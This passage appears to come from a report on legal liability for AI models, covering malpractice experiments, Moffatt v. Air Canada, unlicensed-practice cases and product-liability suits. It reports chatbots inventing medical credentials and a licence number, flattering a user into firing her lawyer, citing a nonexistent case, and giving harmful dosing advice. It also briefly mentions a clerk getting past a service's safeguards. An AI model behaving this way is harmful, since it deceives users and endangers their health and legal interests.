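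Legal scholars worried that doctors would avoid using models, because a doctor who follows unusual advice departs from standard care and may be liable if the patient is harmed. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, tested the idea on 2,000 American adults. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in the United States and extended it to Germany, where judges rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts.

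Each participant read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose doctor consulted the hospital's AI system about her chemotherapy. The system recommended either the standard dose or a different one, the doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the treatment harmed her. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision. Rearranged by the dose she received, the average ratings were:

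| Dose the doctor gave | Dose the AI advised | US adults | German adults | German doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard | Nonstandard | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Nonstandard | Nonstandard | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Nonstandard | Standard | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

The Americans rated doctors 0.42 points higher when the AI agreed with the dose, whichever dose it was, and 0.29 points higher for giving the standard dose. The German doctors thought a nonstandard dose was as reasonable as the standard one if the AI had advised it. All three groups gave their lowest rating to the doctor who gave a nonstandard dose when the AI had advised the standard one.

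Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that malpractice law need not deter doctors from using AI. That goes a little far, because the study used a single story, which participants rated alone and without hearing expert witnesses. No participant read about a doctor who had no AI, so the ratings cannot show whether a doctor is legally safer not using it.

Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which mock jurors judged a radiologist who had missed an abnormality. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that jurors were more likely to blame the radiologist if the AI had detected it. Telling them how often the AI made mistakes reduced this effect, which makes sense because a careful doctor has more reason to overrule a system that raises many false alarms.

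The order of work also matters to jurors. In a 2026 experiment by some of the same researchers, nearly 300 mock jurors heard one of two versions of a case in which a radiologist missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged, according to Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*. The radiologist read the scan either only after the AI had flagged it, or both before and after. Jurors blamed the radiologist less when there were two readings. A hospital could adopt that routine immediately, although it would lose some of the time that the AI saves.

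Doctors expect to remain responsible. All ten physicians interviewed for *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (2025) worried about colleagues relying on AI without thinking critically. One said of prescribing that "it's still 100% on me". Another was unsure how recording a decision to accept or reject the AI's advice would affect a later lawsuit. The experiments suggest that a doctor who overrules a system should write down why, because the system's advice will probably be in the record.

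### When not using a model is careless

In March 1928 two tugs, the *T.J. Hooper* and the *Montrose*, were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast when a gale sank two of the barges off New Jersey. Neither tug had a working radio. Other tugs had heard the weather forecasts and taken shelter. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, and the defendants argued that they had followed the usual practice of their trade. In 1932 Judge Learned Hand rejected this defence, writing that a whole trade "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices" and that courts must ultimately decide what care requires.

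Hand later put the test as a formula. A precaution is required if its burden, B, is less than the probability of the harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L:

B < P × L

Suppose a lawyer needs 15 minutes, worth $100, to look up every case in a brief that a model drafted. If one such brief in 50 contains an invented case, and each of those briefs costs the client and the other side $10,000, the expected loss from not checking is $200 per brief. Skipping the check is then negligent, even if every lawyer in town skips it. If the lookup is automatic and costs almost nothing, it is still required even when models very rarely invent cases.

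Courts can therefore more easily require professionals to use software that checks their work than a model that does it for them. A radio gave the tug's master information and left the decision to him, and a citation checker does the same for a lawyer. A model that recommends a treatment is harder to assess, because its value depends on how often it is wrong and whether the doctor can spot the errors.

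Medical cases face a further obstacle because American courts have traditionally let doctors' own customs set the standard of care. In a famous exception, Helling v. Carey (1974), the Supreme Court of Washington state found eye doctors negligent for not measuring the eye pressure of a 32-year-old woman who had lost much of her sight to glaucoma. The profession did not routinely test patients under 40, but the court held that the doctors should have done so because the test was simple, cheap and harmless. Few courts have followed the decision, so a patient who argues that a radiologist should have used AI would have a better chance where most radiologists already use it.

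### Whether anyone will still be able to check

The duty to check relies on the professional knowing more than the model's output shows. Stevie Cline, in *Who Learns to Think Like a Lawyer?*, argues that this will stop being true in law. Junior lawyers learn by writing drafts that a senior lawyer corrects, reading related cases, and seeing arguments they trusted lose. If a model writes the draft and finds the cases, the junior lawyer becomes a reviewer before learning what to look for. Cline adds that professional rules require competence and supervision but do nothing to ensure that anyone acquires the necessary skills.

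The argument includes no new data on lawyers, but it fits the trial in which consultants gained no lasting skill from ChatGPT. Cline also cites a study of airline pilots whose manual flying depended more on recent practice than on total hours flown. Aviation authorities responded by encouraging pilots to fly by hand and assessing them periodically, but the legal profession has no equivalent.

Section 299A holds professionals to the skill that members of their profession *normally* have. If the whole profession's skill declined, the standard would fall too, and clients would get worse work and have no claim. Under *The T.J. Hooper*, courts can still find that a whole profession has become careless, but a judge can far more easily require a firm to buy a radio, as in that case, than to train its juniors for years.

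The law makes no allowance for a junior lawyer who has learned less, just as it makes none for a learner driver. A law firm that assigns the checking of AI drafts to someone who cannot do it is itself careless, and has usually chosen that arrangement to save money. The client then has a claim against the firm, which gives the firm a reason to have people do some of the drafting.

### What a firm owes for its chatbot

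In a case decided by a tribunal in 2024, Jake Moffatt had asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares after his grandmother died. The chatbot's reply was that he could buy a ticket and claim the discount within 90 days, but under the policy on another page of the airline's website, the discount did not apply after travel. Air Canada refused when he asked for the money. It argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity.

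In Moffatt v. Air Canada, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims online, rejected the argument. It found that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline had to take reasonable care to make sure the chatbot's answers were accurate. Moffatt did not have to check one part of the site against another. He won about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees. The decision does not bind other courts.

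Other courts have mostly agreed that a company is responsible for its software's statements, but they have not treated every false statement as careless. In 2024 a court in Kiel, Germany, held a business information service responsible for an entry in which its software wrongly reported that a company faced deletion for lack of assets. After xAI's chatbot Grok posted a false claim about the campaign group Campact, a Hamburg court ordered xAI in September 2025 to stop spreading it. In Georgia, the radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI because ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that Walters was accused of embezzlement. He lost in May 2025 because the journalist had not believed the answer, OpenAI had warned users about errors, and Walters had not shown what a more careful company would have done. A customer like Moffatt, who reasonably believes the answer and spends money because of it, has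 a stronger claim.

Jurors may still blame the machine. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, asked 199 American mock jurors to divide the fault for accidents involving generative AI, and 36% assigned some to the AI system itself. When the researchers explained that an AI system cannot legally be at fault, that blame often moved to the victim or the user instead of all going to the firm that ran the system. Jurors may therefore need a clear instruction from the judge to apply Moffatt's principle fully.

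European law spells out some of a firm's duties in advance. The EU's AI Act gives most of its duties for deployers to those who use "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or decides who gets credit. Deployers must:

- follow the developer's instructions
- put a competent, trained person with real authority in charge of oversight
- watch for problems, and suspend use and report if a serious risk appears
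- keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months
- tell people when the system helps to make decisions about them

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but that year EU legislators agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers. Some lighter rules already apply, including a duty since August 2026 to label deepfakes. A firm that breaches the duties on high-risk systems can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The fines go to the state, so an injured person still has to sue under national law, where a breach may help to prove carelessness.

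### The firm that sold the clerk the service

The AI Act would do little to help the clinic even if these events had happened in Europe. A general chat service is not normally a high-risk system. The Act also defines a deployer more narrowly than Moffatt's case might suggest. A firm that sells an AI system under its own name is its "provider". The clerk, who used the chat service privately, is neither a provider nor a deployer.

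*Moffatt* helps the clinic only a little. It makes the firm answerable for what the chatbot told the clerk, but Moffatt was a customer who believed a false statement, whereas the clerk got what they asked for and the clinic never used the chatbot. The clinic therefore has to argue that the firm ran its service without enough care for strangers. American law imposes no general duty to protect strangers from criminals, but a firm can be negligent if its own conduct exposes them to a high risk of crime that it should have recognised.

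If the firm kept the safeguards that came with the model, tested them and had someone review serious alerts, the clinic would struggle to prove the firm was careless, even though the clerk got past the safeguards. If the firm had loosened them because customers complained about refusals, carelessness would be much easier to prove. The firm could not defend itself by saying its competitors had done the same, because the tug owners made that argument and lost.

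Unread alerts matter more in a negligence case than they did to the firm's guilt, because the clinic can rely on what the firm *should* have known. Unopened warnings about the clerk's account are evidence against the firm. If the firm does read them, it has to act on what it learns, because extra knowledge raises the standard of care for companies as it does for individuals, such as a man with a dead ash tree.

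Even a careless firm might not have to pay. Many American courts refuse damages for negligence that costs a stranger money without injuring anyone or damaging property. The clinic would have to argue that the program damaged its property by destroying its data, and courts disagree about whether data counts as property.

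## Deciding whether a chatbot has practised a profession without a licence

To win damages, the clinic would have to prove that a company was careless and that the carelessness cost it money. A licensing board can win without proving either. It can ask a court to stop an unlicensed person from treating patients or drafting wills, even if the patients recovered and the wills were valid.

The clerk is not at risk under licensing law. But other customers may ask the same chat service about a lump or an eviction notice, and its answers can look a lot like work that states reserve for doctors and lawyers.

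### Claiming a licence and doing the work

Licensing laws forbid people to claim a licence they don't have, for example by using the title "physician". They also forbid unlicensed people to do work reserved for licence holders, whatever they call themselves. A plumber who treats her neighbours' infections has done that work even if she never hid that she was a plumber, while a man who advertises as a surgeon but never sees a patient has only made a false claim.

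The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026) quotes a section of the state's Medical Practice Act that makes it unlawful for "any person" to practise medicine without a valid licence. Another section lets only medical doctors present themselves as authorised to practise, by title or otherwise. The Act defines medicine loosely, as the art and science of curing disease and preserving health. California's code is more concrete, and lists diagnosing, treating, operating on and prescribing for any ailment.

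Illinois forbids practising law without a licence, but its Attorney Act doesn't define the practice of law, so judges have had to. In 1931 the state's Supreme Court ruled against a bank that did legal work for its customers. It counted as legal practice any advice or service that requires "any degree of legal knowledge or skill". In the podcast *Why AI Won't Revolutionize Law (At Least Not Yet)* (Rozenshtein, Curl and colleagues, 2026), the law professor Rozenshtein says he looked up New York's rules and found paragraphs about what the practice of law might include, but no definition.

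A licensing board can disprove a chatbot's false claim to hold a licence by looking up the licence number. Proving that the chatbot practised the profession is harder, because the board has to distinguish practising from giving information. Courts often ask whether the advice was for the public or for one person. In 1967 New York's highest court let Norman Dacey keep selling *How to Avoid Probate!*, a bestselling book of legal forms and instructions, because he had no personal relationship with his readers.

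Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross* (2026) draws a similar line for software. A program that compares a used car's warranty with those of 13 other dealers comes close to the line, and one that reaches a legal conclusion about a user's situation crosses it. A chatbot can do both in the same conversation.

### Who counts as the person who practises

A company can practise through a chatbot even though the chatbot is not a person. Pennsylvania's rules for interpreting its statutes define "person" to include a corporation. Illinois has a separate act, passed in 1917, that bans corporations from providing legal services. The rules were once much looser, according to Kalish's *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (2026). An 1842 New Hampshire law gave every citizen over 21 the right to practise law, and companies began competing with lawyers for clerical and transactional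 work only later in the century.

Judges have already applied these rules to software. In 1999 a federal judge in Texas held that the publisher of *Quicken Family Lawyer*, a program that asked questions and filled in legal forms, had practised law without a licence. Within months the Texas legislature exempted software that clearly states it is no substitute for a lawyer, and an appeals court set the ruling aside. In 2007 the Ninth Circuit ruled similarly on a website that prepared bankruptcy papers and chose which property its customers could keep. The Texas judge and the Ninth Circuit both treated the company as practising law through its software.

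Responsibility falls first on the firm that offers the service to the public, usually the deployer. Users who ask on their own behalf break no licensing law, because people may treat their own illnesses and argue their own cases. But a user who sells wills drafted by a model is practising law. Telling customers that a chatbot wrote the will may lower the standard of care, but the seller still needs a licence. A lawyer who drafts with a model works under her own licence. A developer that only supplies its model to other firms is the hardest to hold responsible, because it has no dealings with the client and makes no claims to them.

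### Pennsylvania's case against Character Technologies

Character Technologies runs Character.AI, a site where users design characters for other people to chat with. On 1 May 2026 Pennsylvania's medical board sued the company. According to the petition, a state investigator opened a free account, searched for "psychiatry" and chose a character called Emilie. The site's description read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." He told Emilie that he had been feeling sad, empty, tired and unmotivated.

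The board alleges that Emilie mentioned depression and offered to book an assessment. When the investigator asked whether Emilie could assess him for medication, the character replied that this was "within my remit as a Doctor". Emilie also claimed to have trained at Imperial College London, practised for seven years and registered as a psychiatrist in Britain. When he asked about Pennsylvania, the character claimed to be licensed there too and gave the number PS306189, which is not a valid medical licence in the state. By 17 April the site had recorded about 45,500 user interactions with Emilie.

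The state is asking for a preliminary injunction, a court order that applies while the case continues, and a lasting order to stop. It is not asking for damages, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *Pennsylvania Targets AI Chatbot for the Unauthorized Practice of Medicine* (2026). Under the Medical Practice Act, the board does not have to show that anyone was injured.

The board relies mainly on the false claim. According to a passage of the petition quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Sued by Pennsylvania for Unlawful Medical Practice*, using the title "psychiatrist" to present oneself as authorised is itself unlicensed practice. If the court agrees, it will not have to decide whether Emilie's remarks about depression counted as practising medicine.

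The company replies that its characters are fictional and that every chat carries a prominent disclaimer. According to the law firm Dechert (2026), the company argues that users who know a conversation is fiction cannot reasonably rely on it. A chatbot differs from an actor playing a doctor, who would not be prosecuted, because its users can describe their own symptoms to it and ask for its licence number. The board also does not need to prove that the investigator believed Emilie, so the company's better argument is that a statement in an obvious fiction is not a claim at all. The court would then have to weigh a general disclaimer on the page against a specific answer to a direct question.

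Another difficulty for the board is that a user created Emilie. The petition accuses the company of "allowing" the character to pose as a doctor. A site that hosted a quack's posts could say it had written none of them, but the company's own model wrote Emilie's replies. Other companies have the same problem. *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI* (White, 2026) reports that characters on Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi.AI all gave reporters false Pennsylvania licence numbers. Unless the company prevents it, a model that plays whatever role it is given will probably make up credentials when it plays a doctor.

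Published reports do not yet mention a ruling on the state's request. Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy protection on 12 October, according to *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026). Bankruptcy halts most lawsuits against a company, but it generally does not stop a state from enforcing a public health law, and Pennsylvania is seeking a court order rather than money.

### Nippon Life's case against OpenAI

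The insurer Nippon Life accuses OpenAI of practising law without a licence, and its case does not depend on ChatGPT having claimed to be a lawyer. Graciela Dela Torre had sued Nippon Life after it stopped her disability benefits. In January 2024 she settled and signed a release of any further claims. A year later she suspected mistakes in the settlement, but her lawyer told her that the release prevented her from reopening the case.

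According to Nippon Life's complaint, Dela Torre uploaded her lawyer's message to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her. ChatGPT said he was, and she fired her lawyers. ChatGPT then drafted a motion to reopen the case. A judge denied the motion in February 2025, and she brought the same claims in a new suit. National Law Review's *The Case Was Settled, But ChatGPT Thought Otherwise* (2026) reports that Nippon Life attributes at least 44 filings to ChatGPT, including one that cited a nonexistent case.

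Nippon Life sued OpenAI in federal court in Chicago on 4 March 2026 and left Dela Torre out of the suit. It makes three claims:

- OpenAI interfered with a contract by encouraging Dela Torre to break the settlement.
- OpenAI took part in an abuse of the court process through dozens of pointless filings.
- OpenAI practised law in Illinois without a licence.

The insurer wants $300,000 for its costs, $10 million in punitive damages and an order barring OpenAI from practising law in the state. It also argues that OpenAI's publicity about ChatGPT passing the bar exam encouraged Dela Torre to treat it as her lawyer.

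OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss the case on 15 May. It argued that ChatGPT is software, not a human being, and does not have or use "any degree of legal knowledge or skill", RTÉ reports. The quoted words match the Illinois test of 1931 almost exactly. But the test depends on what the *service* requires, and drafting a motion to reopen a dismissed case requires legal skill whoever or whatever does it. The argument also fits badly with publicity about an exam that measures legal knowledge.

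OpenAI has a better argument, which is that Dela Torre had the right to represent herself and to use a tool to do so. The Law Reporters' *OpenAI Urges Court to Dismiss Insurer's Lawsuit Over Alleged AI Legal Advice* (2026) quotes OpenAI's view that whether her arguments were appropriate was a matter for the judge in her own cases. People without lawyers have long copied motions from form books, and nobody sues the publisher, but a form book cannot read a lawyer's letter and tell its owner that the lawyer is wrong. Pierga cites a Minnesota case under which a lawyer takes on a client by giving advice that a reasonable person would rely on, and thinks that a human who did what ChatGPT did would probably have been practising law.

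Even if ChatGPT's help counts as legal practice, Nippon Life is an odd party to bring the claim. Licensing protects clients from bad lawyers and courts from bad filings, and Nippon Life was Dela Torre's opponent. Its loss is real, but its claims about the settlement and the filings describe that loss better. Its choice of statute is also awkward because, as Kalish notes, it relies on the Attorney Act, which lawmakers wrote for unlicensed individuals, and did not plead the 1917 act on corporations. The case was still pending on 9 October 2026, and everything about Dela Torre's conversations remains an allegation.

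### Three suits over medical advice

Patients and their families have also accused OpenAI of practising medicine without a licence. All three suits concern harm to the person who asked or to someone who followed the advice.

Scott Winters, a former pastor from Florida, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 22 July 2026. He alleges that ChatGPT discouraged him from getting treatment before a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, nearly killed him, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* (2026). Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports that ChatGPT allegedly mixed some of the advice with spiritual guidance. OpenAI says its chatbot is not meant to replace medical professionals.

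David Rosenthal, 39, alleges that ChatGPT helped him choose medicines, told him what doses to take and reassured him when he went against his doctor. CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* (2026) reports that he was in hospital with mental health problems soon after he began using it in 2025. In the third suit, the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the anti-seizure medicine that was keeping her alive. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that she died in 2026.

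If the allegations are true, the dosing schedules in Rosenthal's and the parents' cases fit California's list of medical acts better than Winters' advice does. A leaflet can list the warning signs of a clot, but a plan for lowering one patient's dose week by week is something a doctor prescribes.

According to Moen's review of the dockets, no court had found a chatbot company liable for a death or injury by 25 October 2026. No later report records a finding in any of these three cases.

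Proving unlicensed practice might not help the patients much. In Brown v. Shyne (1926), a chiropractor without a medical licence treated a woman who became paralysed. New York's highest court held that the missing licence did not show he had treated her carelessly, because an unlicensed person can be skilful. She still had to prove that he lacked the skill or care of a doctor. New York later changed that rule for medicine by statute, but the reasoning explains why the same suits also claim that ChatGPT is a defective product, since bad advice may have caused the injuries and the lack of a licence did not.

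### Laws written for chatbots

*The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont, but their rules differ considerably. Illinois' 2025 law forbids anyone to offer therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it, and even a licensed therapist may not let the AI hold the therapeutic conversation. Fines run up to $10,000 a violation. Tennessee's 2026 law focuses on what companies claim, forbidding them to advertise or represent an AI system as a qualified mental health professional.

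The same product could therefore be lawful in Tennessee and unlawful in Illinois. A chatbot that listens to a grieving man and suggests breathing exercises may be doing a therapist's work without claiming to be a therapist. It is less clear how Illinois would treat a general chat service whose owner never mentions therapy, even though many people use such services for it.

California took the narrower approach for health care as a whole. Since January 2026, its rules on medical titles have also barred companies that develop or deploy AI from using words that imply a licensed human is providing the advice. Emilie's claims would clearly breach these rules.

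New York's Senate Bill 7263 would hold operators liable for chatbots that give substantive advice which would be unlicensed practice if a human gave it. Operators could not avoid liability by arguing that software is not a person or by telling users that they are talking to a machine. The original bill gave users a right to sue. Dechert reports that the Senate dropped that right before passing an amended version on 26 May 2026, leaving enforcement to the attorney general, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day. The bill then went to the Assembly, which had not acted on it when Dechert wrote.

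Dropping the right to sue matters because definitions of legal and medical practice are so broad. With that right, any dissatisfied user could go to court to test how far the definitions extend. An attorney general can ignore a chatbot that explains a parking ticket and pursue one that invents a licence number. That discretion makes the rule more tolerable, but it leaves companies unsure which answers are legally safe.

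### Authorising AI to do reserved work

In January 2026 Utah announced a pilot that lets an AI system from Doctronic, a health technology firm, renew prescriptions for about 190 common medicines without a doctor approving each one. The state's agreement with the firm temporarily relaxes the usual rules. The system asks the patient questions, checks the prescription history and passes doubtful cases to a doctor. The pilot excludes painkillers with a risk of abuse, medicines for attention disorders and injections. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the system works alone in that class.

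Renewing prescriptions is a cautious place to start. A doctor has already made the diagnosis and chosen the drug, so the patient has fewer chances to leave out a crucial fact. Many conversations in the British medical trial went wrong because of such omissions. But a doctor might notice at a renewal that the patient has lost weight or seems confused, and a questionnaire would miss this unless it included a question about it.

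The state has agreed not to enforce certain rules against a named company as long as the company keeps to the state's conditions, rather than giving the AI a licence in the ordinary sense. That makes responsibility clearer than it is for a general chatbot, because regulators know which firm is answerable, for which medicines and under which safeguards. Utah's Supreme Court has run a similar scheme for legal services since 2020, allowing some software and some businesses not owned by lawyers to do legal work under supervision.

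A federal bill from January 2025, the Healthy Technology Act, would let AI qualify as a practitioner able to prescribe drugs if the state authorised it and the Food and Drug Administration had cleared it. Adding AI to the list of practitioners would settle the argument about who can be a "person", but a patient given a wrong prescription would still need someone to sue.

### What a licence is supposed to guarantee

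If a model passes every exam that a doctor or lawyer must pass, whether it should do the work still depends on what else a licence provides.

An exam assesses competence by testing a sample of what a professional needs to know. People who do well on that sample have usually studied the rest, and have also finished a degree and often supervised practice, so a model's score is weaker evidence than a person's about what the exam left out. In the medical trial, models that did very well alone did badly when real people typed the questions. An examiner would have to test the service with ordinary patients and repeat the test when the developer changed the model. Utah's 250 reviewed renewals are closer to such a test than a bar exam score is.

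A medical board can suspend a careless doctor, and the fear of losing their livelihood keeps other doctors careful. With a chatbot, the company that owns it faces that risk, since the model has no livelihood to lose. Suspending the service would stop the same mistake everywhere at once, which no board can do with thousands of separate doctors. But it would also cut off every user on the same day, so a regulator may hesitate to do it.

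Insurance is a weaker argument against AI than it sounds. Most states do not require lawyers to carry malpractice insurance, so many licensed professionals cannot guarantee compensation either. Doctronic has a malpractice policy for its system. A large developer can also pay larger claims than a doctor in a small practice, though chatbot companies can go bankrupt, as Character Technologies did.

The duty to the client is the hardest to replace. In February 2026 Jed Rakoff, a federal judge in New York, held that privilege did not protect a criminal defendant named Heppner from having to disclose his conversations with the consumer version of Claude to prosecutors. According to *Designed to Cross*, Rakoff reasoned that privilege requires a trusting human relationship with a licensed professional who owes duties to the client and can face discipline. On the same day a judge in Michigan protected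 a self-represented woman's ChatGPT material, but only because the law protects a litigant's own preparation for a case, and neither judge treated a chatbot as an adviser with duties.

A lawyer's duty of loyalty sometimes requires telling clients what they don't want to hear. Dela Torre's lawyer gave her unwelcome advice that the court's later decision supported, and she fired him. Nippon Life alleges that ChatGPT agreed with her. Developers can train a model to disagree with its users more often, but that wouldn't give users a duty they could enforce, as a client can against a lawyer who flatters them into a hopeless case. A legislature could place the same duty on whoever runs the service. Without that duty, a user would have to rely on ordinary negligence or consumer law.

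### People who cannot afford a professional

Many people who ask a chatbot for legal advice have no lawyer to ask. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States, found in 2022 that Americans on low incomes got no help, or not enough, with 92% of their substantial civil legal problems. Pierga reports that people without lawyers brought half of the new cases in the federal appeals courts in 2025. For people who have no lawyer, it is fairer to compare the chatbot with a search engine or a blank form than with a lawyer.

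The licensing rules are part of why lawyers are expensive. Only lawyers may own most American law firms. Curl, drawing on the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, explains that lawyers in small practices bill for about 2.3 hours of an eight-hour day and spend much of the rest finding clients and doing paperwork. Rozenshtein and colleagues think restrictions on unlicensed practice will keep AI from cutting those costs as much as it could.

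The argument for access is strongest where a person needs only a document, such as an answer to a debt collector's lawsuit, and would otherwise lose by not replying. It is weaker for diagnosis, because people in the British medical trial did worse at diagnosis with a model than with their usual sources. If the complaint is right, the argument also doesn't fit Dela Torre, who had a lawyer and lost him partly because of a chatbot.

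Bad advice can also harm people who never asked for it. An insurer can afford to answer 44 filings, though its customers may eventually pay for that. A tenant suing a landlord, or a parent in a custody dispute, might have to answer as many alone. Banning legal chatbots would spare them that, but it would also take away the only help that many people on both sides can get.

### Licensing as a limit on speech

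Lawyers and therapists work mostly by talking, so licensing rules for them also restrict who may speak. In NIFLA v. Becerra (2018), the Supreme Court refused to treat "professional speech" as a separate category with less First Amendment protection. It still allowed states to regulate professional *conduct* in ways that incidentally affect speech, as malpractice law does.

The Court's latest ruling is Chiles v. Salazar, from March 2026. Kaley Chiles, a licensed counsellor in Colorado who used only conversation, challenged a state ban on conversion therapy for minors, meaning attempts to change a young person's sexual orientation or gender identity. The Court ruled for her 8–1. Justice Gorsuch's opinion held that the law, as applied to her talk therapy, regulated speech according to its viewpoint, because it let counsellors support a client's identity but not help to change it. The justices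 sent the case back because the lower courts had used too weak a test. Justice Kagan agreed, but wrote that a law restricting therapists' speech without taking sides would raise a harder question. Justice Jackson dissented because she thought states must be able to regulate treatment even when it consists of words.

Chiles weakens the argument that a state can turn advice into conduct by calling it treatment, but it does not strike down licensing. The plaintiff had a licence, and the dispute was about which views she could express while practising under it. An Illinois ban on AI therapy applies to every viewpoint, so it raises the question that Kagan left open.

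Lower courts had divided over such rules before Chiles. In 2024 the Fifth Circuit held that Texas had unlawfully restricted the speech of Ronald Hines, a veterinarian, by banning him from advising pet owners remotely without examining their animals. In 2025 the Second Circuit was more lenient towards New York's ban on unlicensed legal practice, which Upsolve, a non-profit, had challenged because it wanted to train volunteers who were not lawyers to help people answer debt-collection suits. The court accepted that the ban restricted the volunteers' speech, but applied a less strict test because the ban did not single out a topic or opinion.

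A chatbot company also has to establish whose speech is at stake. In a lawsuit against Character Technologies by the parents of a 14-year-old who had died, a federal judge in Florida wrote in May 2025 that she was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech, but she let the company rely on its users' right to *receive* speech. That may be the stronger claim, since a person looking for legal information has an interest in the answer whether or not the chatbot has any rights. The parties settled, and the case ended in October 2026 without a final answer on whether the output was speech.

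A rule against false claims to hold a licence is therefore the least vulnerable to a legal challenge, because nobody has much of a right to invent a licence number and no user has an interest in receiving one. Pennsylvania's case over Emilie could succeed even if courts protected everything else the character wrote. A ban like New York's is much more vulnerable, because it would cover truthful advice based on who or what gave it. Its defenders would have to show why a warning, or conditions like Utah's, would not protect the public well enough.

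## Deciding whether the developer must pay for the harm

A medical board can stop a chatbot from posing as a psychiatrist, but it cannot compensate people the chatbot has harmed. They have to sue, and the developer is often the only party with enough money to be worth suing.

The claimant must show that the developer owed them a duty of care, that it acted carelessly or sold something defective, and that this caused the harm. If the user committed a crime in causing the harm, the developer will argue that the crime is the real cause. The developer may also rely on the First Amendment or on Section 230, a 1996 federal law that protects online platforms from liability for what their users post.

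### Careless companies and defective products

A negligence claim is about how a company behaved, while a product liability claim is about the thing it sold. Section 402A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, which most American states follow in some form, makes a seller liable for injuries from an unreasonably dangerous defect even if the seller was as careful as possible. A car can be defective because a worker fitted one brake cable badly, because every car of that model has a weak cable, or because nobody told buyers to replace the cable.

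The chatbot suits concern design and warnings. In such cases courts usually ask whether the maker could reasonably have offered a safer design or a clearer warning, which is close to asking whether the maker was careful. A product claim still helps the claimant, who need not find out which employees were careless and can sue the maker of a defective component, which matters when a developer's model runs inside another firm's service.

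### The suits so far

| Suit | Court and filing date | Main claims | Latest reported step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garcia v. Character Technologies | Federal court, Orlando, October 2024 | Product liability, negligence, wrongful death, deceptive trade practices | Settlement in principle and dismissal, January 2026 |
| Raine v. OpenAI | State court, San Francisco, August 2025 | Defective design, failure to warn, negligence, wrongful death | Coordination with 11 similar cases, February 2026 |
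| Florida State University suits | Federal court, northern Florida, May and July 2026 | Product liability, among others | No ruling reported |
| Tumbler Ridge suits | British Columbia Supreme Court, March 2026; federal court, San Francisco, from April 2026 | Negligence, wrongful death, aiding and abetting, product liability | Order to release the shooter's conversations, December 2026 |
| Doe v. OpenAI Foundation | State court, San Francisco, April 2026 | Negligent entrustment, negligence, defective design, failure to warn | Temporary order locking a user's account, April 2026 |

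The fullest ruling is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Megan Garcia's son Sewell Setzer, 14, became absorbed in conversations with characters based on *Game of Thrones*. He killed himself in 2024, moments after one of the characters asked him to come home to her. Judge Anne Conway let most of Garcia's claims against Character Technologies and Google go forward. A judge at that stage has to assume that the complaint is true, so she decided only which claims the law allows. Her order does not bind other judges. *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026) reported an agreement in principle to settle this case and similar suits.

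In *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025), the parents of Adam Raine, 16, blame ChatGPT for his suicide. OpenAI says that he misused the service and that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times. *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) includes the motion to consolidate them. Five of the eight suits it discusses concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48.

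The Florida State University claimants are victims of the user. The widow of Tiru Chabba, who worked for the university's catering contractor, sued OpenAI in May 2026 (Martin, *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*, 2026). Elizabeth Mall filed *Mall v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026) in July. In June, Florida became the first state to sue over ChatGPT's design, according to Ars Technica's *Florida sues OpenAI, Sam Altman after multiple ChatGPT-linked murders* (2026).

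The suits over the shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, offer the most evidence of what a developer knew. The parents of a critically wounded girl sued first, in Canada (Fortune, 2026). Seven suits followed in San Francisco, and *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reported 30 more in September. British Columbia is also suing, and alleges that OpenAI's leaders rejected an internal recommendation to notify the police (Law360, *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*).

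OpenAI wants Canadian courts to hear these cases. On 3 December, federal judge Scott Corley ordered the release of most of the shooter's conversations with ChatGPT. For her, a central issue was how ChatGPT responded to someone who had identified herself as a minor with mental health problems, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026).

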